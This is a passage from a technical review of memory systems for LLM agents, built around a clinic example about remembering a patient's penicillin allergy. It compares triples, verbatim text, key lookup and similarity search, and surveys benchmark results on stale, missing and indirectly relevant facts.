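- In 38%, a record replaced a specific fact with a broader description.
- In 32%, a record gave the wrong time.
- In 20%, a record attached a detail to the wrong person or thing.
- In 10%, a broad theme replaced a distinctive event.

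In a clinic, the third kind of error could put one patient's allergy in another patient's record. Sun and colleagues told the model to treat the retrieved memories as the main evidence, but it sometimes gave a short, confidently worded record more weight than a more accurate passage.

*SGMem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the conversation's sentences, unedited, as graph nodes and links each one to the session it came from and to similar sentences. The search starts with sentences that match the question, follows links to related ones and then retrieves whole sessions. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for this method and others, with five results of each type retrieved.

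| What the model received | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Relations only (KG-Retriever) | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Entities and relations (LightRAG) | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Sessions | 57.4 | 34.0 |
| Sessions found with the sentence graph | 64.4 | 39.2 |
| Sessions and extracted facts | 65.6 | 47.8 |
| Sessions found with the sentence graph, and extracted facts | 69.0 | 52.2 |

The sentence graph improved scores in every comparison, and adding extracted facts to the sessions improved them even more. The two systems that gave the model only entities or relations scored much worse on LongMemEval, although LightRAG slightly outperformed plain sessions on LoCoMo. These systems weren't designed for conversation, so their low scores are weak evidence against a graph built for a clinic.

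One of Wu and colleagues' results conflicts with An's. RMM, a method that supplied only extracted facts, scored 61.2% on LongMemEval, higher than plain sessions did. A short fact may be easier for a search to match than a whole session, because a session covers many topics. The advantage of original text therefore depends partly on how the system divides and searches it.

Results also differ on how much extracted material adds to the original text. An found no benefit, whereas Wu and colleagues found a large one. A likely reason is that An's chunks and extracted items competed for the same 15 places in the prompt, while Wu and colleagues added facts without removing any sessions. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes findings on graph-based memory as inconsistent. An's result at least suggests that storing both is safe. The combined version scored 1.4 points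 lower than chunks alone on LoCoMo and 2.8 points lower on LongMemEval-S, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Where triples fail

An's extracted items were short sentences, which can hold more detail than a triple. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose long-term memory consists only of triples. A small model trained for the task extracts the triples, and the system ranks them by relevance, importance and how recently it used them. On LongMemEval, its top three results included the necessary evidence for 62.9% of questions, compared with 44.6% for LD-Agent, a system that stores summaries. Triples can therefore work better than summaries, but the experiment didn't compare them with verbatim chunks.

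The quality of the triples mattered. HippoRAG, another graph-based system, found the evidence for 36% of 50 sampled questions using its own triples and 66% using G-Long's. An found that a stronger general-purpose model barely improved extraction, so training a model specifically to write triples may help more than choosing a larger one.

Choi and colleagues also describe two cases in which G-Long failed. When a user asked "What was wrong with it?", the system returned triples about running, a car and grilled food, because it couldn't resolve the pronoun. When another user mentioned painting "old red" barns, it returned one triple about ginger hair and another about disliking the past.

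Both are search failures, but pronouns can cause trouble during extraction too. Suppose a doctor suggests amoxicillin and the patient replies, "I can't have that, it put me in hospital." An extractor that saw only the reply couldn't know which drug to put in the triple. G-Long's training reduces this risk. In one training example, the extractor sees two speakers' lines together and learns that "it" in the second line means tennis. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that complex or ambiguous references could still introduce errors into the graph, and that triples can lose subtle meaning.

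Splitting one statement into several triples can also separate details that need to be read together. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who spent five days in Tokyo to attend a symposium. A graph might store his attendance, his location and the length of his stay as separate triples, and a search would have to find them all to reconstruct the event. Similarly, Doe's remark about ibuprofen might become one triple about ibuprofen and another about warfarin. A lookup that returned only the first would give the warning without its condition.

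Zhou and Han instead store short statements that stay close to the original wording and keep each event together. An tested this approach in the same system as the others. It scored 36.5% on LoCoMo, above the 30.2% for the more heavily rewritten items but below the 47.4% for verbatim chunks in the same run.

### Facts with no matching edge type

A model can interpret a fact correctly and still fail to store it because the schema has no suitable relation. The extraction prompt in *MemORAI* (2026) lists relations for identity, work, preferences and intentions, but none for health or prohibitions. A model given this prompt might write (John Doe, is, allergic to penicillin), which a search for HAS_ALLERGY_TO would miss.

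Stricter systems discard such facts. The software in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) rejects any extraction that uses a type outside its schema. *LEC-KG* (2026) describes a system for building graphs from documents in which a model first tries to replace an unknown relation with the closest permitted one, and the system discards the triple if nothing fits. Discarding facts keeps the graph tidy but makes it less complete, and completeness matters more for a patient's allergies. A forced match can also do harm, for example if the model records ordinary nausea from a drug as an allergy.

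The problem may be small when the schema is broad. In *Wikontic* (2025), a model built graphs from documents using a schema based on Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Only 3.5% of the triples broke the schema's rules, and a graph without them still contained the answers to 93.8% of test questions. But the 3.5% covers only triples the model wrote, so it doesn't show how many facts the model left out. Conversation is also less orderly than written documents, and a clinic's schema would be much narrower than Wikidata's.

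Adding more edge types doesn't fully solve this problem. *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations* (2026) warns that rigid schemas adapt poorly to new tasks and that too many unrelated relation types make retrieval harder. It recommends describing relations in ordinary language within a clearly defined scope.

A clinic could keep fixed edge types for common risks and add a general one, such as OTHER_SAFETY_FACT, for everything else. If a patient said "I don't accept blood transfusions" and the schema had no relation for refusing treatment, the system could store the sentence under the general type. This would help only if every row of Garner's lookup table included that type. The system should also send rejected triples to a person for review, because a doctor can't tell a silently discarded fact from one the patient never mentioned.

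### Keeping the source sentence

The practical lesson from these experiments is to keep the original conversation and use triples as an index to it. Each triple should come with its source sentence, the speaker and the date. When a lookup finds (John Doe, HAS_ALLERGY_TO, penicillin), the harness can put both the triple and the sentence into the prompt, since one extra sentence takes up very little of the context window. The doctor and the model would then have Doe's statement that he "might" be allergic and got a rash when he was five.

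Several systems already store the necessary links. *GAAMA* (2026) describes one that saves every message as a node and links each extracted fact to the messages it came from. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar change to G-Long. GRAVITY keeps the links too, but shows the model only the rewritten record. Sun and colleagues propose fetching the original passage and suppressing or qualifying the record if the two conflict.

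Saving one sentence from a conversation may not be enough to preserve a fact. If a nurse asks, "Are you allergic to penicillin?" and Doe answers, "Yes, since I was a child," his reply doesn't name the drug, so the system needs to save the question as well. *MemORAI* allows for this by letting a triple refer to more than one message.

The clinic can use these links to correct a poor triple, but they don't help if the model never wrote one. The clinic therefore also needs to keep the full conversation in searchable form. A search could still miss the allergy, but it would remain on record. If the clinic later improved its schema or extraction model, it could reprocess the old conversations and add the facts the first attempt missed.

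## Whether retrieval finds the fact that matters

Even if the store holds Doe's allergy, correctly worded and linked to what he said, the harness still has to find it when the doctor asks about strep. It can use only the request and whatever a developer prepared beforehand.

### Three ways to fetch a fact

In an exact-key lookup, the harness combines a subject and a relation, such as John Doe and HAS_ALLERGY_TO, into a key, and the database returns the entry with that key. The lookup can't return an entry whose key is only similar, but the harness must supply both parts exactly as they are stored. R-Memory uses this kind of lookup, and its classifier and action table supply the relation.

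Similarity retrieval needs no such preparation and works as long as the fact resembles the request. But it ranks facts by how closely they resemble the request, and as *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out, a ranked list has no natural cutoff between facts that answer the question and facts that don't. A developer can set a minimum score, as Jena and colleagues did, but an irrelevant fact may score above it and the relevant one below.

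A graph search starts at one entity and follows relations to others, for example from amoxicillin to the penicillins and then to Doe. It can reach facts that share no words with the request. However, someone must have stored every link along the path, and the harness must identify where to start and which relations to follow.

| Method | What the harness must know in advance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
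| Exact key | The subject and the relation, in their stored form | A different wording finds nothing |
| Similarity | Nothing beyond the request | A fact that doesn't resemble the request ranks too low |
| Graph edges | The starting entity and the relations to follow | A missing link ends the search |

### Exact keys and similarity search on a clean store

Zahn and Chana compared the first two methods with putting every fact in the prompt. They store facts as Knowledge Objects, each with a subject, a relation, a value and a note of its source. A small model, Claude Haiku, turns a question into a subject and a relation. The harness looks up that pair in an ordinary database, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the answer from the result.

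The facts were invented drug measurements, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 acts on target TGT-017. With all the facts in its prompt, Sonnet scored 99–100% at every size from 10 to 7,000 facts. Its only errors came in one of five repeats, at 3,000 and 5,000 facts. Accuracy was 100% at 7,200 facts, fell sharply at 7,300 and reached zero by 7,400, as the prompt outgrew the context window.

Key lookup and a standard similarity search that passed its top five results to Sonnet both scored 100% at every size up to 10,000 facts. So either method solves the overflow problem for ordinary facts.

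The two methods differed on near-duplicates. Zahn and Chana wrote 40 statements in ten groups of four. Statements in the same group differed only in details such as the year of a trial and the value it measured. Similarity search ranked the right statement first 20% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four at random. Adding a key match raised this to 100%.

The harness reached that 100% by taking the similarity search results and moving up those that shared key terms with the question, not by the plain lookup. A key made only of subject and relation couldn't have distinguished the statements, because the example group has three trials of the same drug on the same target. A key has to include every detail that separates one fact from another. If Doe's record lists two doses of the same drug from different months, the key has to include the date.

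Near-duplicates caused problems for the search, but in another test Sonnet answered every question correctly when given 1,000 easily confused facts in one prompt.

Zahn and Chana also ran 19 questions that each required two facts, such as finding the drug that inhibits two given targets and then looking up its strength. The system answered 15 correctly when it looked up the facts it needed, compared with 6 when all 500 facts were in the prompt. The four errors with lookup came from failing to split the question into the right two steps. The test is small, but it suggests that fetching only the relevant facts can help a model combine them.

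### What the store protects from compaction

Zahn and Chana tested constraints by placing 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. Each decision appeared once and departed from normal practice, for example by allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. The researchers then summarised the conversation up to three times, with more work between summaries. The figures are averages over five repeats.

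| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 times | 91% |
| Two | 17 times | 62% |
| Three | 31 times | 46% |

The store kept all 20 decisions, but this follows almost entirely from its design, because compaction never touches it. The result would mean more if a model had first had to notice the decisions in the conversation and save them. Zahn and Chana report that having a model extract facts costs $0.36 per 1,000 facts, but they don't report how accurate the extraction is.

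In the test of plain facts, 2,000 measurements were compressed into a summary of about 3,000 characters, and Sonnet was asked about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and responded that it didn't have the other 12. A 40% survival rate is hard to believe, because the summary would have to hold 800 facts in fewer than four characters each. In a separate comparison, the same model recalled nothing after compression by a factor of only five. The true loss is probably larger than the reported 60%.

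Sonnet's behaviour after each kind of loss is more informative than the exact rates. It admitted when a measurement was missing, but when a constraint was missing it went back to normal practice without any sign of doubt. A doctor who asks directly about allergies might therefore be told "I don't know", while one who asks for a prescription might just get the usual drug.

### How far the 100% applies

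In this store, every combination of subject and relation had exactly one value. Zahn and Chana acknowledge that real knowledge is messier. Haiku produced the right key even from chatty messages and from questions that used pronouns, but success fell to 80% when the wording of a question departed from the stored relation. One such question asked for the "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR", while the stored relation was "Ki for EGFR inhibition". The lookup found nothing, although the fact was in the store. Zahn and Chana suggest adding a list of synonyms, which would help only with wordings that someone had anticipated.

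The cost comparison also depends on how many facts are stored. With 7,000 facts, a question cost $0.57 with all of them in the prompt and $0.002 with key lookup, a ratio of 252 before rounding. With 100 facts, it cost $0.009 and $0.002. Few patients have 100 safety-critical facts, so a clinic would save less than a cent per question. Similarity search also keeps prompts short, so the saving is not a reason to prefer key lookup to similarity search.

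Zahn and Chana were testing an invention they had proposed in an earlier paper. Zahn appears as an independent researcher but uses an email address at Coretx, an organisation the paper doesn't describe.

### Facts whose relevance the request does not reveal

A user tells an assistant about a tree nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. Li, Du and colleagues built a test called InMind from 125 such cases (*Keep It InMind*, 2026). In one, a cat owner asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece. In another, someone with a pending application for US permanent residence asks about a short trip to Canada, which could put the application at risk.

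Language models drafted 1,000 cases for InMind from public sources such as guidance on food allergens. The researchers discarded 700 in which a simple search could match the fact to the request. They then removed facts that clashed with the rest of the user's history and had experts check the remainder, which left 113. Experts wrote another 12. InMind therefore contains only cases where similarity search ought to fail, and its scores measure how systems perform in such cases, not how common the cases are.

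A wrong answer could mean that the system never stored the fact, that the model doesn't know what macarons contain, or that the search missed the allergy. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues placed each fact in the middle of a long history, followed by 38 more sessions, and made three checks:

- They asked for the fact directly, which tests storage.
- They put the fact in the prompt next to the indirect request, which tests whether the model can make the connection.
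- They had a model inspect the prompt for each indirect request to see whether the search had delivered the fact.

The table gives the results as percentages. The six memory systems and the plain similarity search used the larger of two embedding models.

| System | Direct question answered | Fact reached the prompt | Indirect request handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the prompt | Not applicable | 100.0 | 84.0 |
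| Plain similarity search | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Keyword search | 53.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Most systems had stored the fact and could return it on request. GPT-5-mini, which wrote all the answers, could usually explain why the fact mattered. The systems failed because their search left the fact out of the prompt in at least 88% of cases.

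Even the 16% for plain similarity search overstates how well retrieval worked, because the fact reached the prompt in only 6.4% of cases. In most of the rest of that 16%, the model probably gave a general warning that happened to cover the user's situation.

In a recorded exchange, xMemory correctly answered a direct question about the user's allergy and added that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. But when asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour and suggested a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession". The search had apparently found the user's taste in fruit, which resembles a request for a dessert, but not the allergy. A doctor who tested a system only by asking what Doe is allergic to would miss this kind of failure.

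More elaborate searches didn't help. A-RAG can search up to 15 times for one request, but each search starts from the model's information about the request. To find the cat owner's note, the model would have to connect lilies with poisoning in cats and then search for whether the user has a cat. HippoRAG 2, which follows links in a graph, scored no better because a graph helps only if it already links the request to the fact. An embedding with eight times as many dimensions raised the share of facts that reached the prompt for all six memory systems, but never above 12%.

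GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, and the scoring didn't penalize needless warnings, so a system that warned about everything might have scored well. Neither flaw could plausibly produce a gap of almost 70 points. When the harness inserted a profile of up to 200 lines in every prompt, the score was 68.8%, which suggests that the search was the obstacle.

*TriggerBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to constraints. In each test case, a constraint is hidden in a conversation, and a later, innocent-looking request shares few words and little meaning with it. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites a score of about 52% for similarity search on this benchmark. That is much higher than on InMind, though the tasks and scoring differ. It would still be a poor score if the constraint were a ban on deleting files.

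### Judging every stored memory

One remedy is to have a model guess what might matter before the search begins. *Memory That Looks Forward* describes Prospection-Guided Retrieval, which expands a goal into a short tree of likely next steps and searches for each step. For macarons, the search would be more likely to find the relevant fact if one of those steps mentioned almonds.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jetriever*, a follow-up to InMind with several of the same authors, argue that guessing can't cover every possible hazard because there is no end to them. The stored memories are finite, so their system, Jetriever, skips the search and checks whether each one contains personal information needed for a good answer, "including indirectly relevant information". A commercial model called Jev does the check and outputs a probability instead of text, and the harness puts the five highest-scoring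 memories in the prompt.

For each request in InMind, Jetriever ranked 241 exchanges between user and assistant. It put the right one first in 84.8% of cases and in the top five in 92%. Keyword search put it in the top five in at most 4.8% of cases and similarity search in at most 2.4%. One user with high blood pressure asked for a cold medicine, and some common decongestants are unsafe for people with that condition. Jetriever ranked the diagnosis first, while similarity search ranked it 54th and keyword search ranked it 178th.

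GPT-5-mini handled 76% of the indirect requests properly when its prompt included Jetriever's top five exchanges, and 84% when it received the fact directly. This is strong evidence that a better way of choosing memories can close most of the gap. But the fact was missing from the top five in 8% of cases, which is too many for relying on such a system alone to catch a drug allergy.

When Jev judged whole sessions instead of single exchanges, it ranked the right one first in only 49.6% of cases, because one remark about an allergy is easy to overlook among other topics. This favours short records, such as a triple with its source sentence.

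The ranking also depended on the model. On 20 of the tasks, Jev and an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, both placed the right exchange in the top 50 in 18 cases, but Jev ranked it first in 17 and Qwen in only 8. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen gave high scores to the useful memory but also to many that were merely plausible.

Scoring 241 exchanges cost $0.008 per request and, at the measured speed, would take about three seconds. The cost rises in proportion to the number of memories, so scoring 100,000 exchanges would cost about $3.50 per request. Filtering them by similarity first would bring back the original problem. A clinic would do better to score only the patient's stored safety facts. Scoring 30 facts would cost about a tenth of a cent, although the harness could include all 30 without scoring them.

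Asking a model to pick from a list is less reliable than Jetriever's results might suggest. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a question and a complete, correct set of memory entries, and asked which entries were needed to answer it. The scoring counted only as many of a model's choices as there were needed entries. By that measure, the best model, Kimi-K3, found 62% of the needed entries, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 56%. When given the right entries, most models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, which suggests that they had more trouble choosing the evidence than using it.

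### Finding all the facts instead of one

If Doe were allergic to penicillin, codeine and latex, a prompt that mentioned only one of these would be dangerous. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether four memory systems could find several related facts. They stored two to five preferences in separate conversations and then asked a question that required all of them. In one example, a user who had mentioned liking fedoras, beanies and bucket hats asked what to pack for a week of mixed weather.

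Another test required the system to connect three facts: Carlos loves rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons make him bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. When asked what Carlos ends up doing on rainy afternoons, one system retrieved the first fact and an unrelated one about a woman who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings. The model then wrongly chose the answer that he backs up files.

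StructMem, which stores memories in a graph, did well on chains but very badly on sets of preferences. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, showed the opposite pattern. Garg and colleagues suggest that graphs represent relations between entities well but tie information too rigidly to one way of dividing it up. Fetching more memories helped with sets of preferences but made little difference elsewhere, and using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't improve accuracy.

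A sample of 100 answers, checked by hand, depended on 364 facts. The systems used 150 of these correctly, failed to retrieve 106, never stored 56 and lost important details from 52. Retrieval therefore caused about half of the failures in this sample, even though the benchmark also includes tests designed to cause storage and summary errors.

Keeping conversations verbatim preserves details, but similarity search over the verbatim text was weakest on chains and sets of preferences. A verbatim archive is therefore a poor way to find every relevant fact.

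R-Memory should handle sets better than StructMem, which fetches the part of the graph around the entities in a request. A query for every HAS_ALLERGY_TO relation that starts at Doe returns all three allergies, whatever the request mentions. Chains are harder, as the amoxicillin example showed.

### Too many facts

A search can also return the right record along with many that the request didn't need. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, measured this by checking which records each system returned, before any model wrote an answer. Precision is the share of returned records that the request needed, and recall is the share of needed records that the system returned.

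In one case, a user asked about the dependencies and possible failures of a login service. The answer required one record about the link between the service and a database called Redis, and another about Redis itself. Mem0 returned the first with 17 unneeded records and missed the second, giving a precision of 1 in 18, or about 6%, and a recall of 50%. When the user asked a more specific question, Mem0 returned both records, along with 16 others.

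The table gives average results for some of the 13 systems that Flynt compared.

| System | Needed records returned (recall) | Returned records needed (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 100% | 100% |
| Plain similarity search | 100% | 9% |
| Mem0 | 99% | 6% |
| Zep | 95% | 9% |
| Open Knowledge Format | 91% | 47% |
| Supermemory | 71% | 22% |

Flynt built both Tenure and the benchmark, and many of the test cases involve problems that Tenure's design handles explicitly, such as nicknames for the same software and identical names in different projects. Developers of the other systems could check how their systems were set up and ask for a new run, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove Tenure's advantage. The store also held only 35 main records, so a system that returns many results by default can hardly avoid low precision.

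For an allergy warning, recall matters more than precision, because a missing allergy does far more harm than a few unneeded lines in a prompt. Still, Liu and Chroma found that text resembling the needed fact can draw attention away from it. In Flynt's longer sessions, the conversation left its first topic for eight turns and then returned to it. Across the session tests, 94% of the records Mem0 retrieved and 89% of those Zep retrieved came from the unrelated turns. Garner's doctor would create the same conditions.

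An unneeded record is more dangerous when it is about somebody else. The AgentMemory system failed Flynt's test of whether one user's records stay hidden from another. A clinic should limit every search to the right patient's records before ranking them, and a lookup that starts at Doe's patient number does this automatically.

Tenure works in a similar order. It first excludes outdated records and those that belong to another user or project, and then matches names and known aliases. A search that uses a new name for something can therefore fail the first time. Flynt prefers such a miss to a list of irrelevant results. That is reasonable for a programming assistant, but in a clinic an unfamiliar brand name could bring up no warning.

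### What the action table solves

Garner's table, which maps actions to edge types, directly addresses the macaron problem. A developer could add a row called FOOD_SUGGESTION that covers recipes, meals and restaurants and looks up HAS_ALLERGY_TO. The nut allergy would then enter the prompt when a user asks for macarons, or even for "something nice for Saturday's bake sale", which doesn't name any food. Nobody has to store the fact that macarons contain almonds, because the model can supply it. In InMind's recorded example, GPT-5-mini warned about almond flour once the allergy was in its prompt.

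The developer only has to foresee that food requests require allergy information, which is much easier than foreseeing every recipe. The wording of a request also matters less, because the classifier chooses among a few broad categories. The classifier can still fail in three ways, and each invented request below is an example of one.

Retrieval can miss a safety-critical fact when the classifier mislabels a request. Suppose the doctor writes, "Email John Doe's wife and tell her he can finish the amoxicillin from last winter." The classifier labels this as correspondence because it asks for an email. The row for correspondence specifies only an address and a preferred language, so the lookup doesn't retrieve John's penicillin allergy. The model then writes a friendly message telling his wife he can take amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. No error appears because the lookup retrieved what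 its row specified.

Zahn and Chana found an 80% success rate for questions with unusual wording. This is the closest measurement of how often a classifier might go wrong, though choosing one of a few action types should be easier than reproducing an exact key. A clinic would need to test the classifier on its own staff's messages, including ones that use abbreviations or mention a drug only in passing.

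The doctor may make a mixed request, such as "Book him an MRI of the knee and start something for the swelling." A classifier that allows only one label chooses DIAG_ORDER. The lookup then adds Doe's implants and any reaction to contrast dye to the prompt, but not the warning that he can't take ibuprofen with warfarin. If the reply mentions the accurate safety information about the scan, the doctor may assume that the system has checked the medication too.

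Garner's design could avoid this by allowing several labels and combining their rows. For a set of actions $A$, the harness would return

$$R(e, A) = \bigcup_{a \in A} R(e, a)$$

When a request involves two actions, the system retrieves every fact that either action requires. This works only if the classifier detects both actions, and the second may be a few words at the end of a long message.

Retrieval can miss a relevant fact when the lookup table doesn't cover the request. The clinic's table covers prescriptions and tests, and a nurse writes, "Doe wants to bake something while he recovers. Any ideas?" If Doe also has a nut allergy, the graph may hold it under HAS_ALLERGY_TO, with his exact words attached. But no row covers baking, so the lookup never runs, and the model may suggest macarons, which contain almonds.

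Adding a row for food solves this case once somebody has thought of it. InMind's other examples suggest how many more cases there are. A pilot preparing for a medical examination asks about antihistamines, a parent of three young children asks about a chest of drawers with a safety recall, and someone who follows halal rules asks about medicine in capsules. A clinic can foresee many of the requests that matter to it because its work is limited and its risks are well known, but this is much harder for a general assistant.

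When no row matches, the safer default is to fetch all the patient's safety facts instead of none. The same reasoning applies when the classifier is unsure. If $p$ is the probability that a request needs the allergy lookup, $H$ the harm of leaving the allergy out and $C$ the cost of including it needlessly, the harness should run the lookup whenever

$$p \times H > C$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that leaving out the allergy is 10,000 times as bad as adding one unneeded line to the prompt. The harness should then run the lookup whenever the chance that the allergy matters exceeds 1 in 10,000. Few requests about Doe's care would fall below that. For a handful of serious allergies, the classifier therefore saves almost no prompt space and could wrongly skip the lookup. It is more useful for facts that are too numerous to include every time and less dangerous to miss, such as how a patient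 should prepare for each kind of scan.

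## Keeping stored facts complete, current and protected

An exact lookup returns whatever the graph holds, including facts that are no longer true. In a conversation, a correction comes after the statement it corrects, so a model that reads both may be able to tell which is true. A graph can return the old triple without the correction. If a patient's allergy record is out of date and nobody updates it, R-Memory will put "severely allergic to Penicillin" at the front of every prescription prompt for years, with nothing to indicate that it may be wrong.

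Most recorded penicillin allergies are wrong. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12% of patients have a penicillin allergy on record and that more than 95% of those patients can take the drug safely. A false entry can lead to a less suitable antibiotic, a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of resistant infection.

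### When a test disproves the allergy

Suppose Doe mentions his allergy on 3 March. On 10 June an allergist gives him a supervised dose of amoxicillin, and he has no reaction. The graph can represent this if each fact has dates, a source and a link to whatever replaced it:

| | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (John Doe, HAS_ALLERGY_TO, penicillin) | (John Doe, TOLERATES, penicillin) |
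| Source | Doe's own statement | Allergist's supervised dose |
| Recorded | 3 March | 10 June |
| Withdrawn | 10 June | – |
| Status | Refuted | Confirmed |
| Replaced by | Second fact | – |

The facts that the system should treat as current at time $t$ are then

$$\text{Current}(t) = \{f \in G : \text{recorded}(f) \leq t < \text{withdrawn}(f)\}$$

A fact counts as current until someone withdraws it. For 1 May, the rule returns the allergy, which explains why a doctor avoided penicillin that month. For 1 July, it returns the test result.

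These dates describe what the clinic believed. Graphiti also stores validity dates, which describe when something was true in the world, and the two can differ. If Doe moves house, his old address was correct until the move. His allergy was probably never real, so an entry reading "allergic from March to June" would be false. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, part of a widely used standard for health records, distinguishes the two cases. An allergy can be "resolved", meaning it has ended, or "refuted", meaning somebody has ruled it out.

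HL7 also requires software to keep displaying refuted allergies. Deleting them is risky because staff sometimes put them back. *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) followed 81 patients whose penicillin allergy a specialist nurse had removed from the record. Within 8 to 16 months, staff had re-entered it for 19 of them (23%), although only one had a new reaction. In 18 of the 19 cases, nobody acknowledged the earlier assessment. The allergy then appeared in a median of 17 further notes per patient. Other studies that Molloy and colleagues cite found lower rates of re-entry, around 7%.

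An extraction model could make the same mistake automatically. If Doe tells a nurse in September that he is allergic to penicillin, as he has believed since childhood, the model will write a new triple dated after the test. A rule that favors the newest fact would then restore the allergy to the graph. The harness should compare sources as well as dates, so that a remark can't override a test, and warn whoever is adding the allergy back. Molloy and colleagues describe a hospital alert that gives this kind of warning.

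A new reaction, however, should override the test. In *PEN-DEL*, a hospital project to remove false penicillin allergies, one patient passed the supervised dose but developed a widespread itchy rash about a week later, and the allergy went back on the record. Doe's chain of replacements may later need a third fact to record such a reaction.

A knowledge graph can keep a patient's allergies current only if somebody enters the test results. In one study that Molloy and colleagues cite, 28% of patients whose tests showed no allergy still had the allergy on record. *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* mentions patients tested at another institution whose records still listed the allergy.

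### How memory systems handle updated facts

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often memory systems return an outdated version of a fact. It used 468 facts from Wikidata, such as the team a cyclist rode for, that had each changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Each system received the old and new versions in order, then a question about the present. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new versions match such a question about equally well.

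Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time, but the old version was still in the prompt. Without dates in the prompt, sorting lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-14B from 56% to 33% and raised GLM-4.6's from 61% to 68%. With the year shown beside each fact, both models scored about 95%. A harness that gives a model both Doe's allergy and his test result should therefore include the dates.

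Murshed also ran several existing systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current version first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, this rose to 83%. A clinic that chose Graphiti for its handling of dates but kept the default search could miss most of the benefit without noticing.

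ERASE, a method that rewrites or deletes old entries when new ones arrive, reached 95% with GLM-4.6. But with Qwen2.5-14B, its search results contained no version of 13% of the facts, and the model had deleted some facts unrelated to the new statement. For allergies, marking an entry as refuted is safer because people can undo it.

Unlike StaleBench, whose updates were explicit, *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 cases in which a new fact makes an old one obsolete without anyone mentioning the old one. In one, a user who cycles to work later says they have broken a leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of the questions correctly with the conversation in its prompt. Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10%, though they ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model that scored 9% by itself.

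The wording of the question strongly affected the results. In the simpler cases, where both statements concerned the same thing, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held. It scored 30% when the question assumed the old fact was still true ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"). The memory system LightMem often retrieved the new fact, but even when it did, it failed 99% of the questions that assumed the old one.

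Whenever a new fact arrives, Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMEM, checks older memories, including those on related subjects, for conflicts. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68%. It scored lowest, 32% and 43%, on ordinary requests such as the commuting plan, which most resemble a doctor's request for an antibiotic.

Doe's remark that he can't take ibuprofen while on warfarin poses the same problem, because he may never mention that he has stopped taking warfarin. The graph can handle this if it links the ibuprofen ban to the warfarin prescription, so that ending the prescription prompts a review of the ban.

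*Supersede* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run background processes that rewrite users' stored memories to keep them current, and that none of these companies has released a benchmark for these processes.

### What an empty result means

The lookup may find no allergy for Doe because he has none, because nobody asked him, because the extraction model missed his answer, or because the harness searched under the wrong patient number.

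A database can treat a missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). Under the closed-world assumption, a patient with no recorded allergy is treated as having none. That assumption suits a list of booked flights, because the airline's system holds every booking. Allergies call for the open-world assumption, because no clinic can be sure it has recorded them all.

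R-Memory implicitly makes the closed-world assumption. When the query returns nothing, the harness adds no warning, so the prompt looks the same as it would for a patient with no allergies. The model is then likely to suggest penicillin, as Zahn and Chana's model followed normal practice when constraints were missing.

The remedy is to record explicitly that the patient was asked and reported no allergies. HL7's standard recommends an entry such as "No known allergies" for this case and a separate "not asked" code for when nobody asked. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* requires a reason whenever the allergy section has no entries. In HL7's *FHIR 30390*, a request to change an earlier specification, the reviewer warned that using one code for both situations "may cause patient harm".

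Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* describes software that follows this rule. An empty response means that nobody asked about allergies, while "no known allergies" has its own code. The software rejects that code if the patient already has an active allergy on record, which prevents a contradiction.

A harness built this way would always insert a line about allergies:

| What the lookup finds | What the harness adds to the prompt |
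|---|---|
| An active allergy | The warning, its source and its date |
| A refuted allergy | The test result and its date |
| "No known drug allergies" | The statement and the date someone asked |
| Nothing | "Allergy status unknown. Ask before prescribing." |

The third row needs a date because a patient can develop an allergy after reporting none. It also needs a scope, since someone with no known drug allergies may still react to nuts. When a new allergy appears, the harness has to withdraw the statement that there were none.

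### Matching people and drugs

All these safeguards depend on attaching each fact to the right person and drug. A system can get this wrong by splitting one person or drug into two entries, or by merging two into one.

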